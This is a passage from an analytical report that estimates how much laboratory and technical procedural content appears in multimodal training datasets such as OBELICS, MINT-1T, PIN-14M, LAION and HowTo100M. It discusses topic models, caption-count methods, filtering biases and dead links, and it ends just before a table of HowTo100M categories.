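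Procedural writing may even lower a page's technical weight. The sentence "Open the tap slowly and stop when the pink colour lasts" contains no word specific to chemistry. If a teacher adds twenty such sentences to a short explanation of acids, the share of chemical vocabulary falls, and the model may assign more of the page to general topics. The pages with the fullest instructions would then add less to the 0.35% than they should. The size of this effect is hard to estimate without classifying some pages by hand.

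### The 250-document inspection

The developers checked 250 documents by hand, mainly for quality. They found photographs in 80% of the documents and drawings, cartoons or other graphics in 29%. In 90%, every image was clearly related to the text. Faces appeared in 46%.

In 30% of the documents, overlapping with these groups, an image contained at least one written word. In 5%, an image consisted of structured text such as a slide, a table or a scanned document. These few images matter because the construction rules delete a table of quantities stored as HTML, but a picture of the same table can survive. A scanned worksheet could also bring in a complete method that neither the text filters nor the topic models examined. The 5% corresponds to only 12 or 13 documents, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The published results don't connect these images with science, and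 most might be company presentations or sports tables.

As with MMC4's hand check, the developers did not record the documents' subjects or note whether they contained instructions. A sample of 250 documents could have given a rough idea of how common the broad category was. If 3.51% of documents were technical, the sample would contain about nine. But if the share were 0.35%, there would be roughly a 42% chance of finding none.

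### The map of 11 million documents

A public map of the collection covers a much larger sample of 11 million documents, about 8% of the total. Nomic, a company that makes software for exploring data, built the map with Hugging Face. Each document is a point, and documents that IDEFICS represents in similar ways lie close together. Duderstadt, Mulyar and colleagues explain in *Atlas Whitepaper* that Nomic's software groups the points into nested clusters, and a language model then writes a short label for each cluster.

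The map also has a word search. Duderstadt and colleagues searched for "race" and found matches in several separate regions, because the word has different meanings in politics and motor racing. A search for "titration" might similarly separate chemistry from medical dosing. The user could then open individual documents to check whether they contain the steps, which is impossible with a table of topic weights.

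The map has revealed problems that the developers' own checks missed. Nomic found a cluster of pages with grammatical but meaningless text, possibly from bad translations or sites that mass-produce low-quality content. Duderstadt and colleagues found another cluster in which a processing error had left a temporary end-of-document marker in the text. The same error seems to have affected the 200-topic table, where the words listed for Transportation include "document", "token", "end" and "replaced", all parts of that marker.

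Nobody seems to have used the map to count laboratory pages. The clusters and their labels were generated automatically, and the company has kept some of the technical details private, so adding up clusters called "chemistry" would have some of the same weaknesses as adding up topics. A search for "titration" would also miss titration pages that never use the word. The map would work better for finding candidate documents for people to read. If physical science accounts for 0.35% of the collection, the map contains about 38,000 physical science documents, far more than enough to estimate what proportion give instructions.

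## MINT-1T: what changes when PDFs and research papers are added

MMC4 and OBELICS contain only web pages, so they miss much technical writing. Universities, companies and journals often publish laboratory manuals, data sheets and articles as PDFs. *MINT-1T* (2024) describes a collection that researchers at Salesforce and four American universities built from web pages, PDFs and arXiv papers. The researchers estimate that most of the PDFs are about science. But the PDFs are a small part of the collection, so their effect on a model depends mainly on how often its developers sample them during training.

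### Turning three sources into documents

| Source | Text tokens | Documents | Mean tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 965 billion | 1,029.4 million | about 940 |
| PDFs | 51 billion | 24.0 million | about 2,100 |
| arXiv papers | 10 billion | 0.87 million | about 11,500 |

The totals are approximate. The team did not download every image from the web pages, so it used a sample of each crawl to estimate how many documents would pass the image filters. The paper also gives two document totals, 927 million and 1,054.3 million, and the table uses the breakdown behind the larger one.

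For web pages, MINT-1T follows the OBELICS method of extracting text and images in their original order, and goes back as far as 2013. It differs mainly in its text filters. OBELICS scores each paragraph by its similarity to Wikipedia, whereas MINT-1T uses a language detector and simple rules, such as a limit on repeated phrases, so an unusual technical word doesn't count against a paragraph.

The PDFs come from links in crawls made between February 2023 and April 2024. The team discarded files over 50 megabytes or 50 pages, which would exclude most textbooks and complete laboratory manuals but keep worksheets and articles. It also dropped pages without text, which would exclude scanned handouts unless someone had added a text layer.

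A PDF records where each block of text sits on the page, but often not the order in which to read the blocks. The software used to build MINT-1T groups the blocks into columns, reads from top left to bottom right, and places each image near the closest text, though it misses some images. It also sometimes reads straight across two columns. A titration worksheet with steps 1 to 4 on the left and steps 5 to 8 on the right could then come out in the order 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8. The method would be impossible to follow in that order, but the worksheet's topic shares would not change.

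MINT-1T limits the aspect ratio of web images to two to one, as MMC4 and OBELICS do. It allows three to one for PDF images because the stricter limit often removed scientific figures and tables. A tall, narrow crop of a burette could therefore be kept if it came from a PDF but removed if it came from a web page.

MINT-1T processed arXiv papers like other PDFs but skipped the later quality and safety filters for them. For the other two sources, a single image flagged as sexual removes the whole document, so documents with many images are more likely to be removed by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image in 200, it would remove 1.5% of documents with three images and 14% of those with thirty.

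### Sorting documents by exam subject

To compare subjects, the developers fitted a 200-topic model to 100,000 documents sampled from OBELICS, MINT-1T's web pages and its PDFs. GPT-4 then assigned each topic, based on its characteristic words, to a subject area of MMMU, a university-level exam for vision-language models. The exam covers art and design, business, science, medicine, humanities and social science, and engineering.

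By this measure, most documents in OBELICS are in the humanities and social sciences. Most of MINT-1T's PDFs are in science, and no area dominates its web pages. MINT-1T's developers suggest that OBELICS leans towards the humanities because its filters favour text resembling Wikipedia, and that the PDFs lean towards science because researchers usually publish in that format.

The contrast between PDFs and web pages is probably real, since it is large and has an obvious cause, but the size of each share is much less certain. MMMU has no area for sport, shopping or family life, so GPT-4 had to fit such topics into academic subjects or leave them out. *OBELICS* lists 20 topics, including Politics (6.35%), Family (5.24%) and Justice (5.16%), which would most naturally go under humanities and social science. Much of the "humanities" majority may therefore be ordinary news and personal stories.

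GPT-4 also had to assign each topic to a single area, so all the weight of a mixed topic, such as Climate in the 20-topic OBELICS table, would go to one area. At an average weight of 0.5% per topic, a dozen misplaced topics could move an area's share by six percentage points. PDFs add another risk, because words such as "table", "figure" and "data" are as common in company reports as in chemistry papers. A topic made up of these words would look scientific to anyone who saw only the word list.

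The paper doesn't make clear whether the three collections shared one topic model or had one each. With a shared model, a misplaced topic would distort all three in the same direction, so comparisons between them would be less affected. It is also unclear, as with the OBELICS tables, whether the shares are topic weights.

Even if well over half of the PDFs were scientific, they would barely change the collection. If half are scientific, the scientific ones make up 1.1% of all documents and 2.5% of all text tokens. The arXiv papers add less than 0.1% of documents and another 1% of tokens. Few of those papers are likely to describe laboratory chemistry, since arXiv mainly covers physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields.

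### What kinds of picture the PDFs add

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the Swiss Apertus 1.5 models and their training data in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. They used CLIP to sort about 1% of the images in six large datasets into 61 types, treating MINT-1T's three sources as separate datasets.

Most of the datasets were split about evenly between photographs and graphics, such as logos, charts and tables. The arXiv images were overwhelmingly graphics, mostly diagrams or charts. Xu and colleagues report that the shares of the five broad classes of graphic in arXiv have a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Since the five shares add up to 100%, one class must make up roughly 86% to 95% of the arXiv graphics. Diagrams and charts also dominated the graphics in the PDFs, but to a much lesser extent.

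Research papers therefore probably add technical subject matter without adding many depicted procedures. A titration curve, for example, plots the results of an experiment but doesn't show anyone doing it. Flowcharts and process diagrams, which can set out the steps of a procedure, were relatively uncommon across the six datasets. These findings depend on the accuracy of CLIP's labels, which the team checked mainly on high-confidence examples, so the shares of less distinctive types could be quite inaccurate.

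### From the dataset to the training mix

A dataset's composition can differ greatly from what a model sees in training. When the developers of MINT-1T trained a model on all three sources, they drew much more often from PDFs and papers than the size of those sources would suggest:

| Source | Share of text tokens in MINT-1T | Share of documents in MINT-1T | Share of interleaved documents in training |
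|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 94% | 97.6% | 50% |
| PDFs | 5% | 2.3% | 45% |
| arXiv papers | 1% | 0.08% | 5% |

The share of PDFs was about 20 times higher in the training mix than in the dataset, and the share of arXiv papers was about 60 times higher. If half of the PDFs and all of the arXiv papers are scientific, the scientific documents from these two sources make up 1.2% of the dataset but 27.5% of the interleaved documents used in training. Half of the training batches contained interleaved documents and the other half contained captioned images, so if the batches were equal in size, these scientific documents would make up about 14% of all the training material.

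The team also trained the model on at most 2,048 tokens from each document, including 128 for each image. An arXiv paper of average length would lose more than four fifths of its text, possibly including the description of the researchers' methods.

Accounts of the mix also differ in their units. Salesforce's announcement, *MINT-1T*, puts web pages at 50% of tokens, whereas the paper puts them at 50% of documents. Because documents from the other sources are longer, web pages at 50% of documents would make up only about 23% of the text if the team had used every document whole. The 2,048-token limit would raise that share by an unknown amount.

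For the first stage of training, Xu and colleagues prepared images from MINT-1T without their accompanying text: 125.0 million from its web pages, 58.8 million from its PDFs and 4.6 million from arXiv. At that stage, a model could learn what a diagram of a burette looks like but not the instructions printed beside it. In a later stage of the smaller model's training, they kept only the arXiv part of MINT-1T.

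Missing images change the mix further, because datasets such as OBELICS and MINT-1T distribute web images as URLs that may stop working. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that only 70.5 million of the 141 million documents in OBELICS were still complete in June 2024. The researchers discarded any document with a missing image, which disproportionately removes illustrated instructions because they tend to have many images. If each image had an independent 80% chance of surviving, 80% of documents with one image would remain, but only 11% of those with ten. The real difference is probably smaller, because images on the same website often disappear together.

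### What the exam scores show

MINT-1T compares three models that differ only in their interleaved training data. On MMMU, the model trained on OBELICS scored 37.6, the one trained on MINT-1T's web pages scored 35.2, and the one trained on the full MINT-1T mix scored 41.3.

PDFs and papers therefore seem to have helped, and the developers suggest that their scientific and technical content explains the gains in those subjects. But the full mix beat OBELICS in every area except business, including art, which the developers say is not well represented in MINT-1T. A more general explanation is that PDFs gave the model practice in reading figures and tables alongside long text, which could help in almost any subject.

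The scores also come from a small test, MMMU's 900-question validation set, and the team appears to have trained each model once. The gap between OBELICS and MINT-1T's web pages is about 22 questions and could easily be chance. The gap between the web pages and the full mix, about 55 questions, is less likely to be chance.

None of this measures procedural content. A model trained on textbooks that explain acids and bases could answer more chemistry questions correctly, even if none of the textbooks described how to do a titration.

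### PIN and the effect of broad labels

*PIN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes PIN-14M, another collection that combines web pages with scientific documents. It has 14 million samples in Chinese and English. In a 20-topic model fitted to 100,000 of them, the largest topic is "Technology and Quality", at 12.54%, and "Digital Technology" has 8.60%. Their combined share suggests that over a fifth of the collection is technical.

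The topic labels "Technology and Quality" and "Digital Technology" sound much more technical than their keywords. The keywords for "Technology and Quality" are "new, system, use, used, quality, power, design, high, time, range", which would suit product advertising. Those for "Digital Technology" include "game", "click" and "app". Some engineering pages probably do belong to these topics.

PIN-14M's sources suggest a much smaller share of technical material than its topics do. Its only specifically scientific source, the biomedical archive PubMed Central, supplies 99,157 samples, or 0.7%. Most of the rest comes from MMC4, OBELICS and a collection of old books. The 0.7% underestimates the total technical material because some of the web pages are also technical, and because a whole article counts as one sample, just as a single page of a novel does. Even so, the two technology topics have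 a combined share about 30 times as large.

The topic model looks weak. "Time" is one of the ten keywords for 19 of the 20 topics, and "new" is one for 14, so each label depends on a few distinctive words. The published ratios also add up to only 84%, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. As in MMC4, the most clearly procedural topic is about food. "Cooking and Recipes" has a ratio of 4.34%, and its keywords include "add", "make" and "minutes".

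### Datasets that choose their subjects

Some later datasets were built around deliberately chosen subjects, so their breakdowns are weak evidence of what the web contains. *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents 100,000 illustrated documents, of which 34,771 are in a category called "Tutorial". These tutorials are procedural, but they all come from Xiachufang, a Chinese cooking website, and contain little or no laboratory work. Any chemistry is more likely to be among the 21,138 Wikipedia articles. InterSyn, the dataset in *A High-Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation* (2025), has eight subject areas, including animals, scenery and food, but none is science or engineering.

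Other teams select instructions from much larger collections. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from OmniCorpus, a collection of illustrated web pages. A language model labelled a small sample by topic, and the team used those labels to train a faster classifier, which searched the whole collection for tutorials, encyclopedia entries and design pages. A language model then checked the results. After further filtering, 20 million documents remained, but this total doesn't separate tutorials from the other two kinds.

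Some later steps could damage the instructions this search had found. Deng and colleagues removed images containing more than 100 tokens of text, which would include many photographed worksheets. They also had a language model summarise any passage of more than 300 tokens between two images. A summary of a titration method might keep the sequence of steps but lose the volumes. As training went on, the team raised the remaining documents' share of the sampled data from 5% in the main stage to 15% and finally 20%.

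Companies that build their own collections describe similar choices. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists textbooks, manuals, guides and patents among the document types its filters favour. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's researchers classified all their illustrated web documents by subject, using a model trained for the task. They could presumably calculate the share of technical pages from those labels, without a topic model.

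*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a collection built from PDFs in the life sciences, chemistry and materials science. Its developers measured how well a language model predicted each page's text with and without the page's figures, tables and equations. They kept a page only if including these improved the prediction by more than a set amount. This favours pages whose text discusses a figure. A complete written titration method could fail the test if its photograph didn't help the model predict the text.

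## LAION: estimating rare subjects from billions of captions

An image-text pair has only a few words, which is too little text for a topic model, unlike most web pages and PDFs. Researchers who study the LAION datasets therefore count the names of things in captions, and sometimes check the images too. Their lists include many birds, cars and household objects but very little laboratory equipment. Only a few figures exist for individual pieces of equipment, though some methods could produce a fuller count.

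### The datasets

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022. To build the larger dataset, Schuhmann and colleagues searched Common Crawl's records for images with alt-text, downloaded them, and dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. The caption "flask" meets the text minimum. A simple circuit diagram might fall below the image minimum, because a small line drawing can take up very little space. The CLIP cutoffs then removed about nine tenths of the remaining pairs.

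LAION-5B contains 2.32 billion image-text pairs with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion with captions whose language the software could not identify. Identification often failed because the caption was only a product name, a place name or a string of search keywords. A catalogue entry such as "Burette 50 ml Class A" could easily end up in this third group. Several of the counts below would then miss it, because they use only the English part.

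LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a Stanford Internet Observatory researcher found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.53 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and other researchers, and adding no new content. The stricter of Re-LAION-5B's two versions also leaves out most sexual images, bringing the removals to about 3% of the original dataset. These changes hardly affect technical content. Even if none of the removed images were technical, a subject that made up 1% of the original would make up only 1.03% of the stricter version.

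### What alt-text leaves out

An image-text pair leaves out the text that surrounded the picture, and its caption can also fail to mention what is happening in the picture. In search results shown by Schuhmann and colleagues, a query for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset returned a picture captioned "sun snow dog", which names the animal and the setting but not the action. A caption like "burette flask pink" would likewise omit the student opening the tap.

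The format also separates images that belong together. For each pair, LAION-5B stores the image's URL and dimensions, the text, the CLIP similarity, and scores for watermarks and sexual content, but not the URL of the web page or the image's position on it. An illustrated guide with eight photographs therefore becomes eight separate pairs. Even if a teacher wrote "Step 4: open the tap slowly" as alt-text, a user of the dataset could not reliably find step 5.

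As in OBELICS, a picture of a worksheet can still supply a complete method, but how much of it a model can read depends on the image's size. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that all images in that dataset are 256 by 256 pixels. A full page of instructions would be illegible at that size, though a developer can use the dataset's links to download larger copies.

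LAION probably contains many images of technical subjects and equipment, fewer images of procedures being carried out, and very few captions that describe procedures.

The purpose of alt-text also affects which equipment appears. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, which found that 22.1% of images had no alt-text and that 10.9% of the images with alt-text had unhelpful text such as "blank". Search engines use alt-text to index pictures, so website owners often write it to attract visitors. A shop selling pipettes therefore has much more reason to describe its pictures carefully than a school posting photographs of a chemistry lesson.

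### What CLIP selection favours

Filtering by CLIP similarity changes the mix further. Hong and colleagues measured this on a sample of 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a collection of web images and alt-text that had not yet gone through a CLIP filter. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity and compared them with the whole sample. A group's share after filtering is

share after = share before × pass rate of the group ÷ overall pass rate

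English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all captions. They therefore made up about 57% of the captions that passed (35.5% × 0.48 ÷ 0.30). Stock-photo agencies and American and British news sites also had much higher pass rates than average.

The study has no category for science, but its result matters here because stock photographs of laboratories are common. In an invented set of 1,000 agency pictures with captions like "scientist using pipette in laboratory" and 1,000 school pictures with captions like "Year 10 open day", if half of the agency pictures and a tenth of the school pictures pass the filter, the agency's share rises from 50% to 83%. Many agency pictures are staged, with a model in a white coat holding a flask of coloured water, so the filter could favour staged pictures over pictures of real laboratory work.

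The size of the effect in LAION is uncertain. LAION-5B kept only about a tenth of its candidates, which suggests a stronger shift than in Hong and colleagues' test. But Schuhmann and colleagues scored other languages with a separate multilingual model and a lower cutoff, so the shift towards English was probably weaker.

### Counting names in captions

Parashar and colleagues' caption-matching method, which combines a synonym search with a language-model check, is fast enough for very large datasets. They searched the English part of LAION-5B for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard test set of labelled photographs, and retrieved 400 million captions in five hours. That is an average of 400,000 per class, but most classes have far fewer.

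The choice of synonym can change a count substantially. In LAION-400M, "ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine". A search for laboratory glassware would need both British and American spellings, such as "burette" and "buret".

"Pipette" would also be a good test of the language-model check. In a laboratory, a pipette is a tube for measuring and transferring small volumes of liquid. Pet shops use the word for single-dose tubes of flea treatment, and cosmetics companies use it for the dropper in a bottle of serum. Given a suitable definition, a language model could probably discard "flea treatment for cats, 3 pipettes", but "glass pipette with rubber bulb" might remain ambiguous.

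The reported precision of more than 85% is based on only 32 image-text pairs per concept, so a single mistake changes the figure by about three percentage points. Parashar and colleagues also tuned their definitions on those same pairs, so precision on the remaining captions could well be lower.

### Adding an image tagger

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, wanted to know whether models perform better on things that appear more often in their training data. They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks and counted them in five datasets, including LAION-400M. The count has three steps:

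1. A program reduces the words in each caption to their dictionary forms and builds an index of which captions contain which word. For a name with several words, it finds the captions that contain all of them. "Lab coat" would therefore match "black lab in a winter coat".
2. An image tagger called RAM++ estimates the probability that each concept on the list is present in each image. It works from descriptions of the concepts that GPT-4 wrote. A concept counts as present if its probability is at least 0.7.
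3. The final count includes only pairs in which both the caption and the image match.

Requiring both matches should exclude the Labrador and most of the flea treatments, but it also excludes a clearly visible pipette if the caption is "scientist at work". Udandarao and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7, even though it would also miss some correct tags, because they found too many wrong ones at 0.5 and 0.6.

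Their list of 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, chosen to test what models find difficult, suggests that the count can be far too low for ordinary tools. The list includes "ladle" and "letter opener" alongside obscure birds and aircraft. Its most frequent concept has a count of 9,489, so at most one pair in about 44,000 is counted as showing a ladle. That seems low for a utensil sold by so many online shops. If the tagger misses ladles, it may also miss laboratory spatulas and glass tubes.

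### Checking the images behind the captions

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, studied how many pictures of a person or an artist's work an image generator needs before it can imitate them. A caption may mention a person who is not in the picture, so they corrected their caption counts with a classifier. For each name, they downloaded up to 100,000 of the images whose captions mentioned it. They then compared these with a small set of verified reference images, using one recognition model for faces and another for art styles. The corrected count is

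images showing the concept = captions naming it × (downloaded images that show it ÷ downloaded images)

On average, the person or style was present in only 60% of the images whose captions named it.

This 60% applies to people and art styles, and there is no good reason to use it for laboratory equipment. Shops that sell pipettes nearly always show them, which would raise the share. But a caption for a box of pipette tips also contains the word "pipette", and the picture may show only the box.

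Udandarao and colleagues found mismatched images and captions in only 5.31% of LAION-400M, and a hand check of 200 pairs gave a similar 7%. These results seem to conflict with Verma and colleagues' figure because the two studies use different standards. Udandarao and colleagues treated a pair as matching if the image and caption shared any one of the 4,029 concepts, so a picture of a woman at a desk with the caption "woman with pipette" would pass because of the woman. Verma and colleagues checked whether the image showed the particular thing named, which is the relevant test for counting pipettes.

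Verma and colleagues also looked for people whom the captions don't mention. They used software to search 100,000 random images from the English part of LAION-5B for the faces of ten celebrities. The software found 120 appearances, but the captions named the person in only 6 of them. They consider the misses small because even the worst case, Abraham Lincoln, accounts for only 0.051% of the sample, but searching the captions alone would have missed 95% of the appearances.

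That 5% may be too low, because some of the faces are probably false matches. The 52 pictures of Lincoln in the sample would imply about 1.2 million in the English part of LAION-5B, which is hard to believe. The result still gives little reason to trust captions for laboratory equipment. Verma and colleagues say the method would fail for things so common that nobody mentions them, such as phones, shoes and trees. Pipettes are less common, but someone captioning a photograph of a busy laboratory may find them just as unremarkable.

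### "Pipette" in an invented collection

All the counts in this example are invented. Suppose a collection of 400 million pairs includes 40,000 images of laboratory pipettes, distributed as follows:

| Caption | Pairs | Images showing a laboratory pipette |
|---|---|---|
| "Pipette" in the laboratory sense | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| "Pipette" in another sense, such as flea treatment | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only another name, such as "pipet" | 4,000 | 3,000 |
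| No name for it, such as "scientist at work" | all other pairs | 25,000 |

Caption matching with synonyms finds 24,000 captions. If the language model makes no mistakes, it discards the 5,000 about other products and leaves 19,000.

The tagging method starts with the 20,000 captions that contain "pipette". If the tagger recognises 70% of the 12,000 pipettes in those images and makes no false matches, the count is 8,400.

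The classifier correction starts with the same 20,000 captions. If the classifier is accurate, it finds a pipette in 60% of their images, or 12,000.

| Method | Count | Share of 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Caption matching with a language-model check | 19,000 | 0.0048% |
| Captions and image tags together | 8,400 | 0.0021% |
| Captions with a classifier correction | 12,000 | 0.0030% |
| True number | 40,000 | 0.0100% |

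Caption matching comes closest here, partly because 4,000 of its 19,000 images show a box, a rack or something else related to pipettes instead of a pipette, which offsets some of the pipettes it misses. If only 1,000 pipettes had no name in their captions, instead of 25,000, the true number would be 16,000. Caption matching would then overcount by 3,000, while the other two methods would still undercount. A researcher who had only the captions could not tell which situation applied.

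None of the three methods distinguishes a pipette in use from one in its packaging, so a shop's product photo counts as much as a photo of a student measuring liquid. The methods estimate how many images show equipment, and the number that show procedures could be far smaller.

### Laboratory terms in the published lists

The clearest example is the lab coat, which Udandarao and colleagues mention while discussing concepts that occur more than 10,000 times in CC-3M and CC-12M, two smaller collections of captioned web images. CC-12M, the larger, has about 12.4 million pairs, so lab coats would make up at least 0.08% of one of the collections. At the same rate, LAION-400M would have at least 330,000 pairs with lab coats.

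That extrapolation is rough. Across all the concepts, frequencies in CC-12M and LAION-400M have a correlation of 0.74, which is fairly strong but still allows large differences on any single concept. Lab coats are also a poor indicator of laboratory work, because doctors, pharmacists and actors in toothpaste advertisements wear them too.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include a beaker, a Petri dish and an oscilloscope. Parashar and colleagues and Udandarao and colleagues both counted how often the ImageNet classes appear in LAION, and the second team released its data, so a reader could look up these three objects without processing LAION again. To train a classifier, Parashar and colleagues also took up to 500 images per class from LAION-400M and obtained about half a million in total, so the dataset must contain at least close to 500 images for most classes, probably including the beaker. But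 500 images are only about 0.0001% of the dataset, and the true number of beakers could be hundreds of times larger.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often captions in LAION-400M mention 146 concepts in 15 groups. Ten everyday objects, including chairs, bottles and phones, appear in an average of 1.63% of captions each, and ten colours in an average of 2.16% each. The list has no laboratory equipment, and its closest entry is "engineer", one of ten human roles. Even an exact figure for that word would be weak evidence of engineering content, because the captions could belong to staff portraits or job advertisements.

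The rate for any single piece of laboratory equipment is likely to be a small fraction of 1.63%, because a pipette or an oscilloscope is surely mentioned much less often than an everyday object like a chair. The total for hundreds of such terms could be considerably higher, but adding their rates would count a caption like "beaker, flask and pipette set" three times.

### Searching for a whole field

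Schuhmann and colleagues mention projects that searched LAION for images of faces and of invasive species. If researchers find and verify 10,000 images of a subject, the dataset contains at least that many, but this lower bound is only informative if the search was thorough.

Parashar and colleagues' search for satellite images shows how weak such a bound can be. They searched LAION for the ten land types in EuroSAT, a test set of satellite photographs. They found at most one image each for "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation", and concluded that satellite images are very rare in LAION.

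Vocabulary could explain at least part of this result. A news site captioning a satellite photograph is more likely to name the place, the flood or the wildfire than to write "herbaceous vegetation". Similarly, a search for "volumetric analysis", the textbook name for the group of methods that includes titration, would probably find very few photographs of titrations. Search terms need to come from people who write captions, such as shop owners, journalists and teachers, as well as from specialists.

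Schuhmann and colleagues also released an index for finding similar images, which partly avoids the vocabulary problem. A researcher could start with photographs of titrations and retrieve images with similar CLIP representations, even if their captions are unhelpful. The result is a ranked list, so counting the titrations requires someone to choose a cutoff that separates them from similar images, such as cocktails and perfume bottles.

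### Dead links

LAION distributes links and captions, so a count that uses images depends on how many links still work. Girrbach and colleagues used a September 2022 copy of LAION-400M, which contained 375.7 million pairs, or 90.7% of the original. Verma and colleagues, whose paper appeared two years later, could download an average of 74% of the images they wanted. They were looking for celebrities and artists in other LAION datasets, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of how quickly links disappear.

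Missing images bias a subject's estimated percentage if that subject's images disappear at a different rate from the rest. An online shop may delete its pictures when it stops selling a product, and a school may lose years of photographs when it replaces its website. Suppose school laboratories originally made up 0.10% of a dataset, and 50% of their images survive, compared with 74% of all images. School laboratories would then make up 0.10% × 0.50 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.07%, of the surviving images.

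The effect on absolute counts can be larger for rare subjects because Verma and colleagues scaled results up to the full number of captions only for concepts with more than 100,000 candidate images. For concepts with fewer, which probably include most laboratory terms, they counted only the images they could download and confirm. With 26% of links dead, those counts would be about a quarter too low before any other errors. In the invented pipette example, the researchers would download 14,800 of the 20,000 images and confirm 8,880 pipettes instead of 12,000.

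### What the large audits measured

The largest audits of LAION have focused on people and harmful material, so their labels don't identify technical content. Schuhmann and colleagues ran a detector for sexual images that flagged 3% of LAION-5B. Girrbach and colleagues describe other studies that searched for hateful captions, sexualised descriptions of minorities, and stereotypes about occupations.

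Girrbach and colleagues' own project is the most complete. They ran a person detector on every available image in LAION-400M and obtained 276.8 million boxes around people. Discarding boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high left 199.9 million, in 107.5 million images. They checked 200 images by hand and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. They then trained classifiers to label each person's apparent gender and ethnicity, and found, for example, that captions with crime-related words accompany pictures of men more often than expected.

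The project shows that a research team can label every image in a dataset of this size, so an audit of laboratory content need not rely on captions. Girrbach and colleagues used a vision-language model to write a short description of each of the 199.9 million people, covering clothing, posture, activity and surroundings, and released the descriptions. An auditor could search them for "lab coat", "microscope" or "soldering" to find people doing technical work in pictures whose original captions mention none of those things.

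Such a search would have gaps. About 71% of the available images have no person large enough to receive a description, so the search would miss most pictures of equipment alone. The person detector may miss a close-up of two hands and a burette. The vision-language model could mistake a pen for a pipette, or describe a staged photograph as a real experiment, so someone would need to check a sample of the results by eye. But the descriptions record what people are doing, which alt-text often leaves out, and searching them would require no new image processing.

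## HowTo100M: procedures in plenty, few of them from laboratories

HowTo100M focuses on actions more than LAION, whose captions often leave out what the people in a picture are doing. Miech and colleagues collected HowTo100M's 1.22 million narrated videos by searching YouTube for instructions, so most of the dataset is procedural, but very little of it seems to come from laboratories. The subcategory most likely to include school science has 0.45% of the clips. Counting car maintenance and household repair as technical work would raise the total to about 16%.

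### From a wikiHow article to a set of clips

Miech and colleagues took their tasks from wikiHow, which then had about 120,000 articles. They wanted tasks that a camera can show, such as making peanut butter, so they kept 12 of the site's categories and dropped more abstract ones such as Relationships. They then filtered the titles by main verb, using a partly automatic process that kept physical actions such as "make", "build" and "change" and discarded verbs such as "be", "accept" and "feel". This left 23,611 tasks, about a fifth of the articles.

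One of these tasks is "Build a Desk", in the Hobbies and Crafts category. The team put "how to" before the title, searched YouTube and considered the first 200 results. They kept videos that had English subtitles, at least 100 views and at least 100 words, and that lasted no more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). The subtitles could come from the uploader, YouTube's speech recognition or automatic translation. The team also removed duplicates when a video appeared in several searches. *VideoMix* (2025), a paper on a tool for combining how-to videos, reports totals of 95 videos for "Build a Desk" and 58 for "Build a Bookshelf".

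A laboratory video could fail at any of these stages. The examples in this table are invented:

| Requirement | Laboratory example that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| An article on wikiHow | A technique that only professionals use |
| One of the 12 categories | Advice on running a testing laboratory, under Finance and Business |
| A physical main verb | "Understand Titration" |
| A place in the first 200 results | A school's video that ranks below hundreds of others |
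| English subtitles | A demonstration set to music |
| At least 100 views | A video that a teacher made for one class of 30 |
| At least 100 words | A close-up of the colour change with two sentences of commentary |
| At most 2,000 seconds | A recording of a 45-minute practical lesson |

The first three requirements matter most, because a task that fails one of them never leads to a search. The verb rule also makes selection depend heavily on how a title is worded. "Make an Indicator from Red Cabbage" should pass, while "Find the Strength of an Acid" might not, although the second task involves more laboratory work. In practice, the rule left the subcategory Dining Out with only one task, fixing a shaky table at a restaurant.

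The searches could have produced up to 4.7 million videos (23,611 × 200), but the dataset has only 26% that many. Duplicates, missing subtitles, the other cutoffs and searches with few results presumably account for the difference. The paper doesn't report how much each contributed, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the minimum number of views removed many school videos.

### wikiHow as a sampling frame

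A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws a sample. For HowTo100M, the frame is the list of wikiHow tasks, and a subject's share of the dataset follows from it:

share of videos = number of tasks × mean videos kept per task ÷ total videos

The number of titration videos on YouTube has little influence on this result, because each search stops at 200 videos. If the list included ten laboratory techniques, they could supply at most 2,000 videos, or 0.16% of the dataset. At the overall average of 52 videos per task, they would supply 520, or 0.04%. If wikiHow's volunteers wrote articles on ten more techniques, the share would roughly double without anyone posting a new video.

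This arrangement favors cooking because every dish can have its own article. The Recipes subcategory alone has 7,972 tasks, a third of the list. HowTo100M is therefore weak evidence of how common laboratory videos are on YouTube, let alone on the web. The developers also warn on their project page, École Normale Supérieure's *What is HowTo100M*, that the mix of activities may not be representative of the world's population.

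The wikiHow articles are also a poor guide to what happens in the videos. *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023) describes the steps in the articles as very generic and often inconsistent with the footage. For example, a wikiHow article on titration might include rinsing the burette as a first step, even if none of the collected videos show it.

### The twelve categories

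Miech and colleagues report these totals. The percentages are calculated from their rounded video counts.
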